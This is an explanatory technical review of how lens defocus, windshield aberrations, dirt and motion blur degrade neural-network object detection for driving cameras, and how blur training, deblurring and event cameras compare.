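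All of these simulations add computed blur to photographs or rendered scenes. According to *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, the standard robustness benchmarks often model defocus too simply and ignore the differently shaped kernels that real optics produce. The paper proposes two sets of more realistic blurs, OpticsBench and LensCorruptions. Ray-traced blur is more realistic but may still differ from the blur of a real lens. Seizinger, Zhou and Timofte (2026), in *The RealDefocus Benchmark for Defocus Deblurring*, note that networks trained to remove synthetic defocus give unsatisfying results on real photographs.

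### The windshield as an extra lens

Many forward-facing cameras look through the windshield. For decades, windshields were judged by how well a driver could see through them. A camera with a telephoto lens uses many pixels for each degree of view, so small bends in the light that a driver would never notice can spread over several pixels.

Manufacturers can't fully control the curvature and thickness of windshield glass over small areas, so the glass in front of the camera acts as a weak, irregular lens. In *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023) examined the two measurements that the industry uses to check the glass and concluded that neither is sufficient.

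The older measurement is refractive power, the strength of the glass as a lens. Light from a distant point arrives as a flat wavefront. The windshield delays some parts more than others, which leaves the wavefront slightly bent, and refractive power is the curvature of that bend. In practice, suppliers measure it only horizontally and vertically. Suppose the delay at position (x, y) is

W = k·x·y

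The second derivative of W is zero in both x and y, so the measured refractive power is zero. But the curvature is k along one diagonal and −k along the other, so the glass bends light in opposite ways along them. This blurs the picture, and the standard measurement misses it. Opticians call this oblique astigmatism.

Some suppliers have begun to specify MTF instead. Wolf and colleagues object that a windshield has no MTF of its own that can be multiplied by the camera's. Multiplying MTFs works when one stage blurs an image that another has already formed, as when software blurs a photograph. The windshield and the lens both act on the light before an image forms, so their wavefront errors add, and the blur depends on the total. If the glass adds half a wavelength of defocus, a lens with an error of minus half a wavelength cancels it and the picture is sharp. Behind the same glass, a lens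 with an error of plus half a wavelength brings the total to a full wavelength. A test at the glass factory can't distinguish these cases. MTF readings also vary with lighting, target distance and camera settings, so comparisons between two sites are unreliable even with nominally identical equipment.

A related study from Volkswagen, its software company CARIAD and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology examined how much this harms neural networks. In *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) simulated windshields with random amounts of defocus and astigmatism, up to one wavelength each, after checking the simulation against a real windshield. One of the two networks they tested, HRNet, labels every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. It was trained on the KITTI dataset, whose camera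 sat on the roof of the car, so an unknown windshield had not already affected the images. The other network, from CARIAD, also detects vehicles, traffic lights and signs.

Defocus reduced HRNet's accuracy more than astigmatism did. Both networks responded similarly to the simulated windshields. HRNet also became overconfident as the images got worse, because its accuracy fell further than its confidence. A confidence threshold chosen with sharp images would then let through more wrong answers than the designers intended. The evidence for detectors is indirect, because the CARIAD results combine all of that network's tasks into one score. The researchers cite one earlier figure for a related task, a loss of up to ten percent in traffic-sign classification accuracy.

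### Condensation, dirt and a badly blurred lens

Dust or a water drop on the front of the lens is too close for the camera to focus on, so it appears as a soft patch that dims or smears part of the scene. A film of condensation scatters light over the whole image, lowering contrast and softening edges.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, listed how each part of a camera could fail and simulated 130 variants of the resulting damage on KITTI street photographs. They then tested six car detectors, four using one camera and two using a stereo pair. The detectors' average precision on clean images was between 86 and 90.

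Blur was simulated by replacing each pixel with the average of a square around it, using 25 sizes of square. With a square of 10 by 10 pixels, no detector scored above 60, although a person can still make out the vehicles. The two stereo detectors failed too, even though only one of their cameras was blurred.

Most dirt did little harm. Over 36 dirt patterns, the single-camera detectors' scores averaged between 84 and 88, and none fell below 74. Raindrops did more harm, with averages between 67 and 74 and a low of 21. The worst cases of ice and condensation severely reduced the scores of all six detectors. These results depend heavily on which pictures of dirt or droplets the researchers chose, and they used only three for condensation. The test laid semi-transparent pictures over photographs, which hides parts of the scene but doesn't scatter the light from the rest, so it probably underestimates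 the blur from a fogged lens.

The same researchers fed damaged images to a simulated self-driving car over 2,700 drives. Blur spanning 12 by 12 pixels was among the five worst failures, along with condensation, even though the driving software's training had included blurred images. But the simulated camera's images were only 384 pixels wide, so the equivalent blur on a KITTI photograph would be nearly 40 pixels across, which is far more than slight blur.

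### Why detectors on Virtual KITTI lost so little

*SS-SFR* seems to contradict these findings. Jakab and colleagues blurred the 2,126 computer-generated street images in Virtual KITTI, which are modelled on real KITTI drives. The average MTF50 fell from 0.245 to 0.119 cycles per pixel, but the detectors' overall accuracy changed by less than 2 percent. They suggest that an out-of-focus camera may not significantly affect object detection on the road. The table compares the sharp images with the strongest blur, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.

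| Detector | All objects, sharp → blurred | Medium objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 69.5 → 69.2 | 86.8 → 85.6 | 51.3 → 56.1 |
| YOLOF | 60.1 → 59.2 | 80.3 → 78.4 | 26.2 → 30.6 |
| DETR | 61.9 → 61.1 | 73.0 → 70.6 | 44.0 → 42.3 |

The blur was strong enough to matter. As explained earlier, the reading of 0.119 is too high, and the kernel alone limits the MTF50 to about 0.062. Ceccarelli and Secci's 10-by-10 square has an MTF50 of about 0.060, so the two studies applied almost the same amount of blur to images of similar scenes, but one set of detectors fell from nearly 90 to below 60 and the other hardly changed.

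The results most likely differ because Jakab and colleagues trained each detector on images with the same blur as its test images, whereas Ceccarelli and Secci's detectors were trained without added blur. The later *SOLAS 1.1* supports this explanation. Its detectors, trained without defocused images, lost accuracy as the defocus grew, even though its four image collections included the computer-generated Virtual KITTI. Computer-generated scenes alone therefore do not make a detector immune to blur. When Jakab and colleagues then trained Align DETR on defocused images, it regained the lost accuracy.

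Rendered images may make blur easier to learn because they have almost no sensor noise, and Gaussian blur weakens fine detail without erasing it. For example, if a pattern repeats every 5 pixels and its light and dark parts differ by 100 brightness levels, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 pixels reduces the difference to about 4 levels. A network can still use that difference in a clean rendered image. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, and at night the noise can easily exceed 4 levels.

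An effect of object size is harder to rule out. On small objects, two of the three detectors scored more than 4 points higher under the strongest blur. Blur is unlikely to have made distant cars easier to find. The scores for small objects probably vary by several points between training runs because the test set had only about 213 images, so a real loss of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed. Scores for medium objects are steadier, and they show a small loss for all three detectors.

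Averaging may also hide failures, because mAP doesn't measure how many cars or people a system with a fixed threshold would have missed. Virtual KITTI consists of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the researchers split the frames individually between training and testing, almost every test scene also appeared in the training data.

So the result is good evidence that a detector can learn to work with a known, uniform blur. It doesn't show that a car's camera can go out of focus without consequences, because the blur a camera develops in use may be neither known nor uniform. Developers often can't tell how much blur a detector has already learned to handle. *ARDÁN*, a 2024 study of automotive cameras, points out that public driving datasets label objects but lack information about the lenses' image quality.

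### Does sharpness predict detection?

If MTF predicted detection, a carmaker could set one sharpness limit and reject every camera below it. Several results suggest that this won't work.

Braun's 2022 conference talk, *MTF as a performance indicator for AI algorithms*, described applying different simulated optics to a large collection of driving photographs and running a standard detector for cars and people on them. Optics with clearly different MTF curves produced exactly the same precision-recall curves. One possible reason is that two lenses can differ on the test bench while both are still good enough for the detector. In Müller and colleagues' table, an offset of half a wavelength makes the image measurably softer but lowers average precision by less than one point.

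*On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon, 2025), a General Motors study of lens design, reached a similar result. It compared a round lens opening with a plus-shaped one and two narrow slits. The plus shape gave a better MTF than the round one everywhere in the image. The team simulated each opening on about 41,000 computer-generated images of traffic lights and signs, and trained and tested 80 small YOLOv8 networks. They found no statistically significant difference between the openings, even for signs less than 23 pixels across, and suggest that carmakers could save money with smaller lenses.

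The data do not fully support that suggestion. Each network was trained and tested on images made with the same aperture, as on Virtual KITTI. Five training runs per condition were too few to detect a small difference, and the smallest objects made up only about 1 percent of the total. The study does show that a modest gain in sharpness may not help a detector already trained on images from the same lens.

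In the windshield experiments, Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor found that HRNet's accuracy did not follow the MTF at 0.25 cycles per pixel, the frequency that some suppliers now use in their requirements. The MTF at this frequency can be higher for a blurrier image. In simple defocus, a blur disk with a radius of 2.4 pixels removes all contrast at this frequency, but a disk with a radius of 3.3 pixels leaves 13 percent, with the light and dark stripes swapped.

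Two other measures tracked accuracy more closely. The Strehl ratio is the area under the whole MTF curve divided by the area for a perfect lens. Optical informative gain, which the researchers introduced, is the same ratio computed from the squared MTF. Both cover coarse and fine detail, which probably matters because detecting a nearby truck and a distant pedestrian depends on different frequencies.

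Geever and colleagues proposed Shannon information capacity in 2026, partly because it also responds to noise. In outline, it adds up, over all frequencies,

log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

When the signal power is 15 times the noise power, the expression gives 4 bits. Blur that halves the contrast cuts the signal power to a quarter, which lowers the result to 2.2 bits. Doubling the noise power instead lowers it to 3.1 bits, but MTF50 is not designed to measure noise.

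On the simulated chart of people and cars, every detector tested had roughly constant accuracy above an information capacity of 0.25 bits per pixel. Such a plateau would explain why moderate losses of sharpness often do no harm. The advantage of information capacity over MTF50 mentioned earlier, 1.66 bits against 0.49, is for one detector, YOLOv10m. Knowing the information capacity narrows down that detector's accuracy about as much as sorting it into three equally likely groups would, while knowing MTF50 narrows it down less than sorting it into two would.

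The varied contrast put MTF50 at a disadvantage, and there are other reasons for caution. The researchers call the study preliminary, and a flat simulated chart has none of the field curvature that complicated Molloy and colleagues' results. One author works for Imatest, which sells image-quality tests and publicizes the paper on its website. The paper appeared in an IEEE journal, and the commercial interest doesn't make it wrong, but a comparison by researchers without such an interest would carry more weight. It would need to use real cameras, vary blur, noise and contrast separately, and include the Strehl ratio as well as MTF50.

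MTF is still useful for checking that a camera matches its design or has not changed since it left the factory. But to set a blur limit meant to protect pedestrians, the developer also has to measure how the particular detector performs as blur increases, for objects of the relevant size and in each part of the image. The developer has to repeat the measurement after retraining the detector or moving the camera behind a different windshield.

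## Blur from movement and what training or deblurring recovers

Even a perfectly focused camera records a blurred image if it, or something in front of it, moves while the sensor is collecting light. This blur can change from one frame to the next, so a factory can't measure it in advance the way it can measure a focus error. But a short calculation gives its length in pixels.

### The length of a motion streak

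A point at angle θ from the direction the camera faces lands f·tan θ pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length divided by the width of a pixel. For the example camera used earlier, with a 6-millimetre lens and 3-micrometre pixels, f is 2,000 pixels. If the camera turns at ω radians per second during an exposure of t seconds, the angle changes by ωt. Near the centre of the image tan θ is almost equal to θ, so the point moves by

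blur length = f × ω × t

A car that takes a right-angled corner in 4.5 seconds turns at 20 degrees (0.349 radians) per second. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the streak at the centre of the image is 2,000 × 0.349 × 0.01, or about 7 pixels. The streak is a third longer at 30 degrees from the centre, because a point's distance from the centre of the image is proportional to the tangent of its angle, which grows faster there.

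If the camera is still and a person crosses its view at speed v and distance d, the person covers v × t metres during the exposure, and the lens scales that down by the distance:

blur length = f × v × t / d

With the same exposure, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second, 20 metres away, leaves a streak of 1.5 pixels. Driving straight ahead also blurs the image, mostly towards the edges. When the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, a person standing 3 metres to one side of its path leaves a streak of about 8 pixels from 10 metres away and half a pixel from 40 metres.

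Blur from camera rotation has the same length in pixels at every distance, so it obscures distant people most. A person half a metre wide spans 100 pixels at 10 metres but about 12 at 80 metres, where a 7-pixel streak covers more than half their width. *Fast Motion Deblurring for Feature Detection and Matching Using Inertial Measurements* (2018) describes rotation as typically the main cause of motion blur and estimates the streak from a gyroscope alone. *A Shape-Aware Total Body Photography System for In-focus Surface Coverage Optimization* (2025) calculates that, when a camera circles a standing patient, the camera's rotation adds 2.32 pixels of blur and the patient's swaying adds 0.44.

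Some cameras have an image stabilizer, which shifts the lens or sensor to counter the camera's rotation but can't correct for a pedestrian's movement. Researchers have used sound to disturb image stabilizers and cause motion blur.

### Why cameras expose for longer in the dark

The number of photons that reach a pixel varies at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the variation is about √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio can't exceed √N. Goesele, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses*, use the rule of thumb that an image becomes acceptable at a ratio of 10, which takes 100 photons per pixel.

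By their photon-count formula, a green pixel in the example car camera at f/2 needs at least 27 milliseconds to collect 100 photons from a mid-grey surface at 10 lux, roughly the light under street lamps. An exposure that long lengthens the turning car's streak from 7 to 19 pixels and the crossing pedestrian's from 1.5 to 4. In full sun, at 50,000 lux, about 5 microseconds would be enough. These are best cases, since the formula assumes that the lens and sensor waste no light. Dark clothing would need a longer exposure.

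Even in daylight, a car camera can't always use a very short exposure, because LED traffic lights flicker and a brief exposure may catch the lamp while it is off. Jamdar (2026), in *ISET-LFM*, notes that lights pulsing above 90 times a second look steady to people, and that camera hardware designed to reduce the flicker adds motion blur. At 90 pulses a second, one cycle lasts 11 milliseconds, and an exposure that long gives the turning car a streak of nearly 8 pixels.

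Cameras can reduce motion blur by taking more than one exposure. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has developed a camera design that captures a long and a short exposure within the same frame time. The company says this reduces night-time blur by up to about five times under optimal conditions. Goesele and colleagues instead combined a rapid burst of short exposures. A printed QR code was hard to read in a single long exposure and very noisy in a single short one, but combining the burst reduced both problems.

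### Five suspected causes

Sayed and Brostow's 2020 study, whose baseline Faster R-CNN was an example at the start, is still the most thorough investigation of what helps a detector cope with this kind of blur. They suspected five causes for the loss of accuracy and tested a remedy for each.

| Suspected cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The whole image is too blurred to use | Run a deblurring network first |
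| Blur removes texture in one direction only | Shrink the image along the blur, then undo the change in the feature maps ("squint") |
| Blurred images differ from the training images | Train on varied distortions (AugMix), or adjust the network's internal averages to each new image |
| The training labels are wrong for blurred objects | Re-centre the blur and enlarge the boxes |
| Motion blur is really several different problems | Train a separate network for each kind |

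Few photographs in COCO are blurred, so the researchers had to make their own blur. At each small step along the simulated camera path described earlier, their generator changes the camera's velocity by

P × (random push − I × current position)

The second term pulls the camera back towards its starting point, and the parameter I sets how strong the pull is. A large P produces the scribbles, and a small P produces the nearly straight streaks. To imitate shorter exposures, the generator cuts the path off at 1/25, 1/10, 1/5 or 1/2 of its full length. The full length is 96, presumably in pixels, so the shortest exposure would smear a point along about 4 pixels.

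The researchers prepared 180,000 such kernels and trained most of their blur-aware networks on 10 percent sharp and 90 percent blurred images. The table gives the mAP on COCO at an IoU of 0.5.

| Method | Sharp | 1/25 of path | 1/10 | 1/5 | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 58.5 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| Deblurring first | 55.5 | 49.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 6.3 |
| AugMix | 59.3 | 53.1 | 38.1 | 20.7 | 8.2 |
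| Adjusted averages | 52.1 | 46.5 | 31.3 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Squint, with blur training | 55.7 | 54.3 | 51.8 | 46.2 | 31.4 |
| Blur training | 56.5 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| Specialized networks | 58.6 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 47.7 | 35.9 |

Even the shortest streaks lowered the original detector's score by 7.5 points. Training on blurred images cut that loss to 1.6 points and tripled the score at a fifth of the path. No other single change helped nearly as much. AugMix brought small gains, and adjusting the internal averages lowered the score on sharp images by more than 6 points. The researchers gave the squint method the exact blur kernel, which would not be available to a camera on the road, but it still did no better than plain blur training.

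Deblurring images before detection helped with medium streaks but made detection slightly worse for the shortest ones, lowering the score from 51.0 to 49.2. On slightly blurred images, this deblurring network apparently harmed detection more than the blur did. The blur-trained network scored higher without deblurring at every exposure.

The published tables give the same figures for all three settings of P, probably because of a copying mistake, so they can't show which kind of camera movement does the most harm. A separate sweep over random settings suggests that blur training helps most with long, nearly straight streaks.

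### Where is a smeared object?

Motion blur, unlike defocus, makes an object's position ambiguous because the object occupies several places during one exposure. Suppose a distant pedestrian is 16 pixels wide and the simulated blur smears every point 12 pixels to the right. The center of the smear is then 6 pixels to the right of the original label's center. A detector that centers a 16-pixel-wide box on the smear gets an IoU of only 10/22, or 0.45, so the box counts as a miss.

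Sayed and Brostow corrected this by shifting each kernel to put its weighted centre at the origin, which centres the label on the smear. Training without the correction lowered the score by about 1 point for the shortest streaks and by up to 6.6 points for longer ones. They point out that the motion-blur images of Michaelis and colleagues contain the same mismatch. Misplaced labels may therefore explain some of the accuracy that detectors appear to lose on those images and in later tests that use them.

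The researchers then enlarged the boxes to cover the object's whole path during the exposure. If the centred kernel reaches 6 pixels to either side, the pedestrian's box grows from 16 to 28 pixels wide. Networks trained on enlarged boxes found some objects that the others missed. Against enlarged labels, the specialized networks scored 58.0 for the shortest streaks and 43.8 for the longest, compared with 56.6 and 35.9 against ordinary labels. Part of this gain comes from changing the task, since a large box is easier to match than a small one. Sayed and Brostow describe the new objective as apparently easier to learn.

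Enlarging the box may still be worthwhile for a braking system. An ordinary box marks the middle of the smear, which the person has already left by the end of the exposure, while an enlarged box includes the person's last position. But software that estimates distance from the width of the box would then place the person too close.

### What blur training costs on sharp images

Blur training lowered the COCO score on sharp images from 58.5 to 56.5. A car's camera probably delivers mostly sharp images, so a developer might hesitate to accept that loss. The specialized networks avoided the loss. One handled sharp images and short exposures, and three others each handled long exposures with one kind of camera movement. A small network, ten times as fast as the detector, selected among them for each image and was correct in 93 percent of cases.

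The short-exposure network was trained on 25 percent sharp images, with the rest only mildly to moderately blurred. It scored 58.6 on sharp images, as good as the original, and 56.6 on the shortest streaks. A developer concerned only with slight blur could use this network without the other three or the selector. Specialization made the long-exposure networks much worse on sharp images, and the one for nearly straight streaks scored 14.8. Mistakenly sending a sharp image to that network could harm detection as much as severe blur.

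Sayed and Brostow also tested the networks on more realistic blur. The GoPro and REDS datasets imitate a long exposure by averaging neighbouring frames of high-speed video. RealBlur comes from two linked cameras that photographed the same scene with different exposures. None of the three has hand-drawn bounding boxes, so they treated a stronger detector's output on the sharp frames as the correct answer. The scores therefore measure agreement with that detector, and an object it missed doesn't count.

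| Method | GoPro, sharp → blurred | RealBlur, sharp → blurred | REDS, sharp → blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 35.9 → 19.6 | 42.4 → 29.0 | 42.0 → 24.4 |
| Deblurring first | 10.6 → 2.2 | 31.5 → 28.8 | 40.6 → 31.8 |
| Blur training | 32.4 → 26.5 | 40.9 → 35.6 | 37.0 → 29.2 |
| Specialized networks, with AugMix | 34.9 → 28.2 | 43.2 → 36.4 | 39.9 → 32.6 |

The specialized networks recovered roughly half of the accuracy that the original detector lost to blur in each collection, although all the blur in their training was simulated. They lost 1 to 2 points on the sharp frames of GoPro and REDS and gained slightly on those of RealBlur. Plain blur training lowered accuracy on sharp frames by up to 5 points, a larger drop than on COCO. A developer should therefore measure the loss on sharp images from the intended camera.

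### Why deblurring helped on REDS and failed on GoPro

Deblurring raised the original detector's score on blurred REDS frames by more than 7 points, made almost no difference on RealBlur and ruined detection on GoPro. The first two results may differ because the deblurring network was trained on GoPro, whose blur, like that of REDS, comes from averaging video frames, while RealBlur contains blur from real long exposures.

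The GoPro result is more surprising, because the network had trained on this kind of image. Even the sharp GoPro frames fell from 35.9 to 10.6 after deblurring, and Sayed and Brostow give no reason. In a second test, they made their own blurred frames from the GoPro videos. Deblurring raised the score on these frames from 22.3 to 26.7 and hardly changed the score on the sharp ones. The scenes and the type of blur were much the same in both tests, so the most likely cause of the drop is a difference in how the image files were prepared or loaded, perhaps in how they encode brightness. If so, the drop is poor evidence against deblurring in general, but it shows that a deblurring network can fail badly after a change unrelated to blur.

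Newer networks deblur better but still depend on the blur resembling what they were trained on. *SloMoDeblur* (2025) used slow-motion video from an iPhone to make more than 42,000 pairs of sharp and blurred images, and leading deblurring models performed substantially worse on them than on earlier datasets.

Blur also varies within an image. When a drone moves and rotates during an exposure, a plant at the edge of the frame smears along a different path from one in the centre. *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* (2026) points out that no single correction can then restore the whole picture. A running person in front of a still camera is a harder case, because only the person needs deblurring and software has to find the blurred region first. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *BOCCHI*, warn that models trained to find blurred regions may learn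 to treat smooth areas, such as a plain wall or a clear sky, as blurred. They collected 633 real photographs in which that shortcut fails.

### How far newer deblurring helps detection

Restoring an image before detection now brings clear gains on average. In *CoRE-UIR* (2026), a YOLO11 detector trained only on clean aerial images lost accuracy on synthetically degraded ones, and restoration recovered 75.7 percent of the lost mAP at an IoU of 0.5. That figure covers a mix of degradations, not motion blur alone. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026) reports that deblurring drone video improved the results of the transformer detector RT-DETR, which had scored 21.5 on the blurred frames.

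Restoring images can reduce a detector's errors on average but increase them on some images. Pham (2026), in *TaskGuard*, added motion blur, defocus, rain and noise to 200 COCO photographs at three strengths, restored them with a network specialized in each kind of damage, and compared YOLO11's loss, the error measure used in training, before and after. Restoration increased the loss on 7.8 percent of the motion-blurred images and 24.7 percent of the defocused ones, and its average benefit was about four times as large for motion blur as for defocus. In one rain example, the detector correctly found a cow before restoration but reported a horse with higher confidence afterward. The restored picture looked cleaner, so a person checking image quality by eye would probably have approved it.

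Pham's own method decides for each image whether to use the restored version. It uses the difference between the original and restored versions, and the detector's sensitivity to small changes in each region, to estimate whether restoration will help. This reduced the share of images made worse to 4.8 percent for motion blur and 12.8 percent for defocus, while mAP fell by at most half a point compared with restoring every image. The method was trained only on noisy images, so its success on blur is encouraging. But a system in a car would also have to choose the right restoration network, and Pham made that choice in advance.

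Deblurring also adds delay, and it made Sayed and Brostow's system 12 times slower. In *Motion Blur Robust Wheat Pest Damage Detection with Dynamic Fuzzy Feature Fusion*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the delay of earlier full-image restoration methods at about 300 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 4 metres in that time. In *SSMB*, Zhao, Bellavia and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for skipping deblurring when detecting keypoints, the distinctive spots that software matches between images. They object that deblurring networks rarely run in real time and that they add false detail, which carries over into detection.

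### Building blur into the detector

Training a detector on blurred images does not slow it down in use, and researchers have looked for ways to make this training more effective. In an early example, *It GAN DO Better*, Prakash and Karam (2019) gave one copy of a detector sharp images and trained a second copy on an even mix of sharp and degraded ones. They trained a small extra network to tell the two copies' outputs apart, and trained the second copy to make its outputs indistinguishable from the first's. The extra network was needed only during training. They report better accuracy than with ordinary training on the same images.

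Other recent work deals with blur and detection together. Pham notes that some restoration networks now learn partly from a recognition network's errors, which steers them towards restoring detail useful for recognition. Zhang and colleagues skip restoration and change the detector. Their version of YOLOv11 creates smeared copies of its own feature maps and learns how much of each copy to mix with the original, using more of the smeared copy where the image seems blurred. They trained it on about 3,500 photographs of wheat, plus versions with blur over the whole image or only inside the labelled boxes. On blurred test images it was about 10.4 percent more accurate than standard YOLOv11. The photographs are private and show only wheat, so it is hard to know how much of the gain would carry over to detecting pedestrians.

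The training set may need much less blur than Sayed and Brostow used. In *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025), a large vision-language model was trained on 10,000 images to read measuring instruments. It scored 95.2 when about 20 percent of the images had motion blur and 88.9 when none did. Reading a dial is a different task from finding a person, but the result agrees with the good performance of Sayed and Brostow's short-exposure network, which was trained on more sharp images than the others. The results from Jakab and colleagues' retrained Align DETR suggest the same for defocus.

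All of these methods depend on the detail that remains in the blurred image. Blur that smears each point into a straight 7-pixel streak removes all contrast from stripes that cross the streak and repeat every 7 pixels, and training cannot recover that contrast from a single frame. The network has to rely on coarser detail, detail that runs along the streak, or what it has learned about how people usually look.

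### Cameras without an exposure

An event camera avoids most motion blur because it doesn't capture frames. Each pixel independently sends a signal whenever its brightness changes, timed to within microseconds, so a moving edge produces a trail of separately timed signals instead of the smear an ordinary camera would record. Event cameras also handle a very wide range of brightness, which helps at night. However, an object that doesn't move relative to the camera produces few signals, so most driving research pairs event cameras with ordinary ones.

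*PEOD* (2025) compares detectors that use ordinary cameras, event cameras, or both on difficult scenes. Motion blur caused an ordinary YOLOv8 detector to miss some fast-moving two-wheelers and draw poor boxes around others. An event-based detector and two that combined both cameras did decisively better. But if a detector always combines the two inputs in a fixed way, an extremely degraded ordinary image can spoil the good signal from the event camera.

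*RGB-Event Object Detection Across Operating Frequencies* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that weights ordinary frames and events differently across the image. During training, two small classifiers try to identify each object, one using the frame and the other the events, and the detector learns to favour the source that more often gives the right answer at each location. Events can be more useful for detecting a fast pedestrian, but a parked car may be nearly invisible in them and clear in the frame. The detector relied less on the frame at night.

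The detector reached 63.2 mAP on DSEC-Det, a set of driving recordings, 3.7 points above the previous best. It can also update its output between frames. The ordinary camera delivers 20 frames a second, so a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 69 centimetres between frames. At 180 updates a second, the car travels less than 8 centimetres between updates, and the detector still scored 61.3 mAP. These scores average over many driving conditions, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from frames with motion blur.

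Part of the improvement came from using the ordinary frame at full resolution. The previous best detector shrank that frame to match the coarser event data, discarding three-quarters of its pixels. Shi and colleagues kept the full frame, which alone added 3.9 points. A carmaker that buys an event camera to deal with blur could lose some of the benefit for distant pedestrians if its software shrinks the ordinary image this way.

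## Why detectors miss objects that people can still see

A detector can miss a pedestrian in a slightly blurred photograph even when people can easily see the pedestrian. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can contribute to the same miss. Blur removes fine detail and softens the edges that show where a bounding box should go. Networks may also depend on texture more than people do, and blurred images differ from the training images. Even a modest drop in a detection's confidence score can put it below a fixed threshold, so the detector doesn't report the object. Much of the evidence comes from image classification, in which a network names the main object in a picture but doesn't have to locate it.

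### Fine detail and the size of the object

An object's width in the image depends on its distance:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

With the focal length of 2,000 pixels used earlier, a person half a metre wide spans 50 pixels at 20 metres and 10 pixels at 100 metres. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels limits the MTF50, the frequency at which contrast falls to half, to 0.094 cycles per pixel. At that frequency, the near person is 50 × 0.094 = 4.7 cycles wide and the far person is 0.94 cycles wide, which is less than one light stripe and one dark stripe.

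The same blur affects the far person's limbs more than their overall shape. The centre of a body 10 pixels wide keeps about 99 percent of its contrast with the background, while an arm 10 centimetres wide is only 2 pixels across at that distance and keeps about 38 percent. A viewer still sees a soft upright shape beside the road and can guess from the surroundings that it is a pedestrian, but a detector that relies on arms and legs loses much of the detail it uses.

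Blur does more harm when it is wide relative to the object, which fits Molloy and colleagues' finding that lens blur affects small objects most. The network's structure may add to the problem. Pathak and colleagues compared the features that detectors computed from sharp images with those from images that had lost detail, and found that they differed most in the early layers. Detectors rely on fine feature maps to find small objects, and these maps draw heavily on early layers. Blur therefore probably removes detail from a distant person and also has its largest effect on the layers needed to detect that person.

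Blur may do little to hinder detection of large, nearby objects. Venkataramanan, Facktor and colleagues filmed roads with a phone and ran YOLOv3 on frames with real blur (*Assessing the Impact of Image Quality on Object-Detection Algorithms*). Their accuracy score, from 0 to 1, combines the overlap of the boxes with the probability of the correct class. It was 0.84 for clean frames, 0.90 for slight motion blur, 0.67 for strong motion blur and 0.39 for frames out of focus. These figures appear to come from a test set with only two frames of slight motion blur and six out of focus. The score also weights each object by its area, so a well-detected nearby truck can hide a missed distant cyclist. The frames were 3,840 pixels wide, far wider than YOLOv3's usual input, so shrinking them would have removed much of the blur.

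### Texture, edges and small parts

Slight blur removes surface texture, such as the weave of a coat, before it affects the outline. A network that relies on texture should therefore lose more accuracy than a person does. A 2019 experiment tested for this reliance with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Adults choose the shape about 96 percent of the time and networks typically 20 to 40 percent, as Lu, Thorat and colleagues report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025).

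Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such pictures show which cue a network follows when cues conflict, but the network may not need that cue in ordinary photographs. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers commonly use to train classifiers.) They removed one cue at a time and tested networks and 20 people on the same 16 kinds of object. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted local shape (the edges and small parts of an object) by cutting each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces. The table gives the share of accuracy that remained.

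| | Texture smoothed | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 93% | 65% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 95% | 76% |

ResNet-50, a classifier that also serves as the backbone of many detectors, depended on local shape far more than on texture. That weakens the original claim, but blur can still do harm. With basic training, the network lost 20 percent of its accuracy when texture was removed, while people lost 2 percent. Blur also damages local shape. Burgert and colleagues found that a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels left about 35 percent of the texture and 66 percent of the edge structure. The gentler filter in the table left 52 and 80 percent in a similar setting. However, shuffling damages an image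 differently from blurring, so the 28 percent figure doesn't predict how the network would do on blurred pictures.

The table also shows that training can greatly change this reliance. Lu and colleagues trained networks on images that started out blurred, grey and low in contrast, like a newborn's view, and gradually became sharp. One version chose the shape 83 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent after ordinary training, but lost about 4 points of accuracy on normal pictures. As Gaussian blur increased, a network trained this way roughly matched the accuracy of 20 people, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell sharply. Low contrast contributed more than blur to the shift towards shape, since starting with low contrast alone raised the share of shape choices to 73 percent, while blur alone raised it only to 41 percent.

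The evidence that detectors rely on texture is indirect. Michaelis and colleagues made detectors more robust by training them on repainted images, which fits the idea that detectors normally rely on texture. But Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that repainting can make networks more robust even without strengthening their preference for shape.

### Features outside the usual range

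A network's later layers learn to process the outputs that its earlier layers produce on the training images. If nearly all of those images are sharp, blur can cause the earlier layers to produce outputs that were rare during training.

Suppose a filter responds to a pattern that repeats every 5 pixels. Its output on sharp images is 2, and the next layer ignores anything below 1. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel leaves 45 percent of the pattern's contrast, so the output falls to 0.9 and the next layer ignores it. The rest of the network can then no longer use the pattern, even though it is still in the image.

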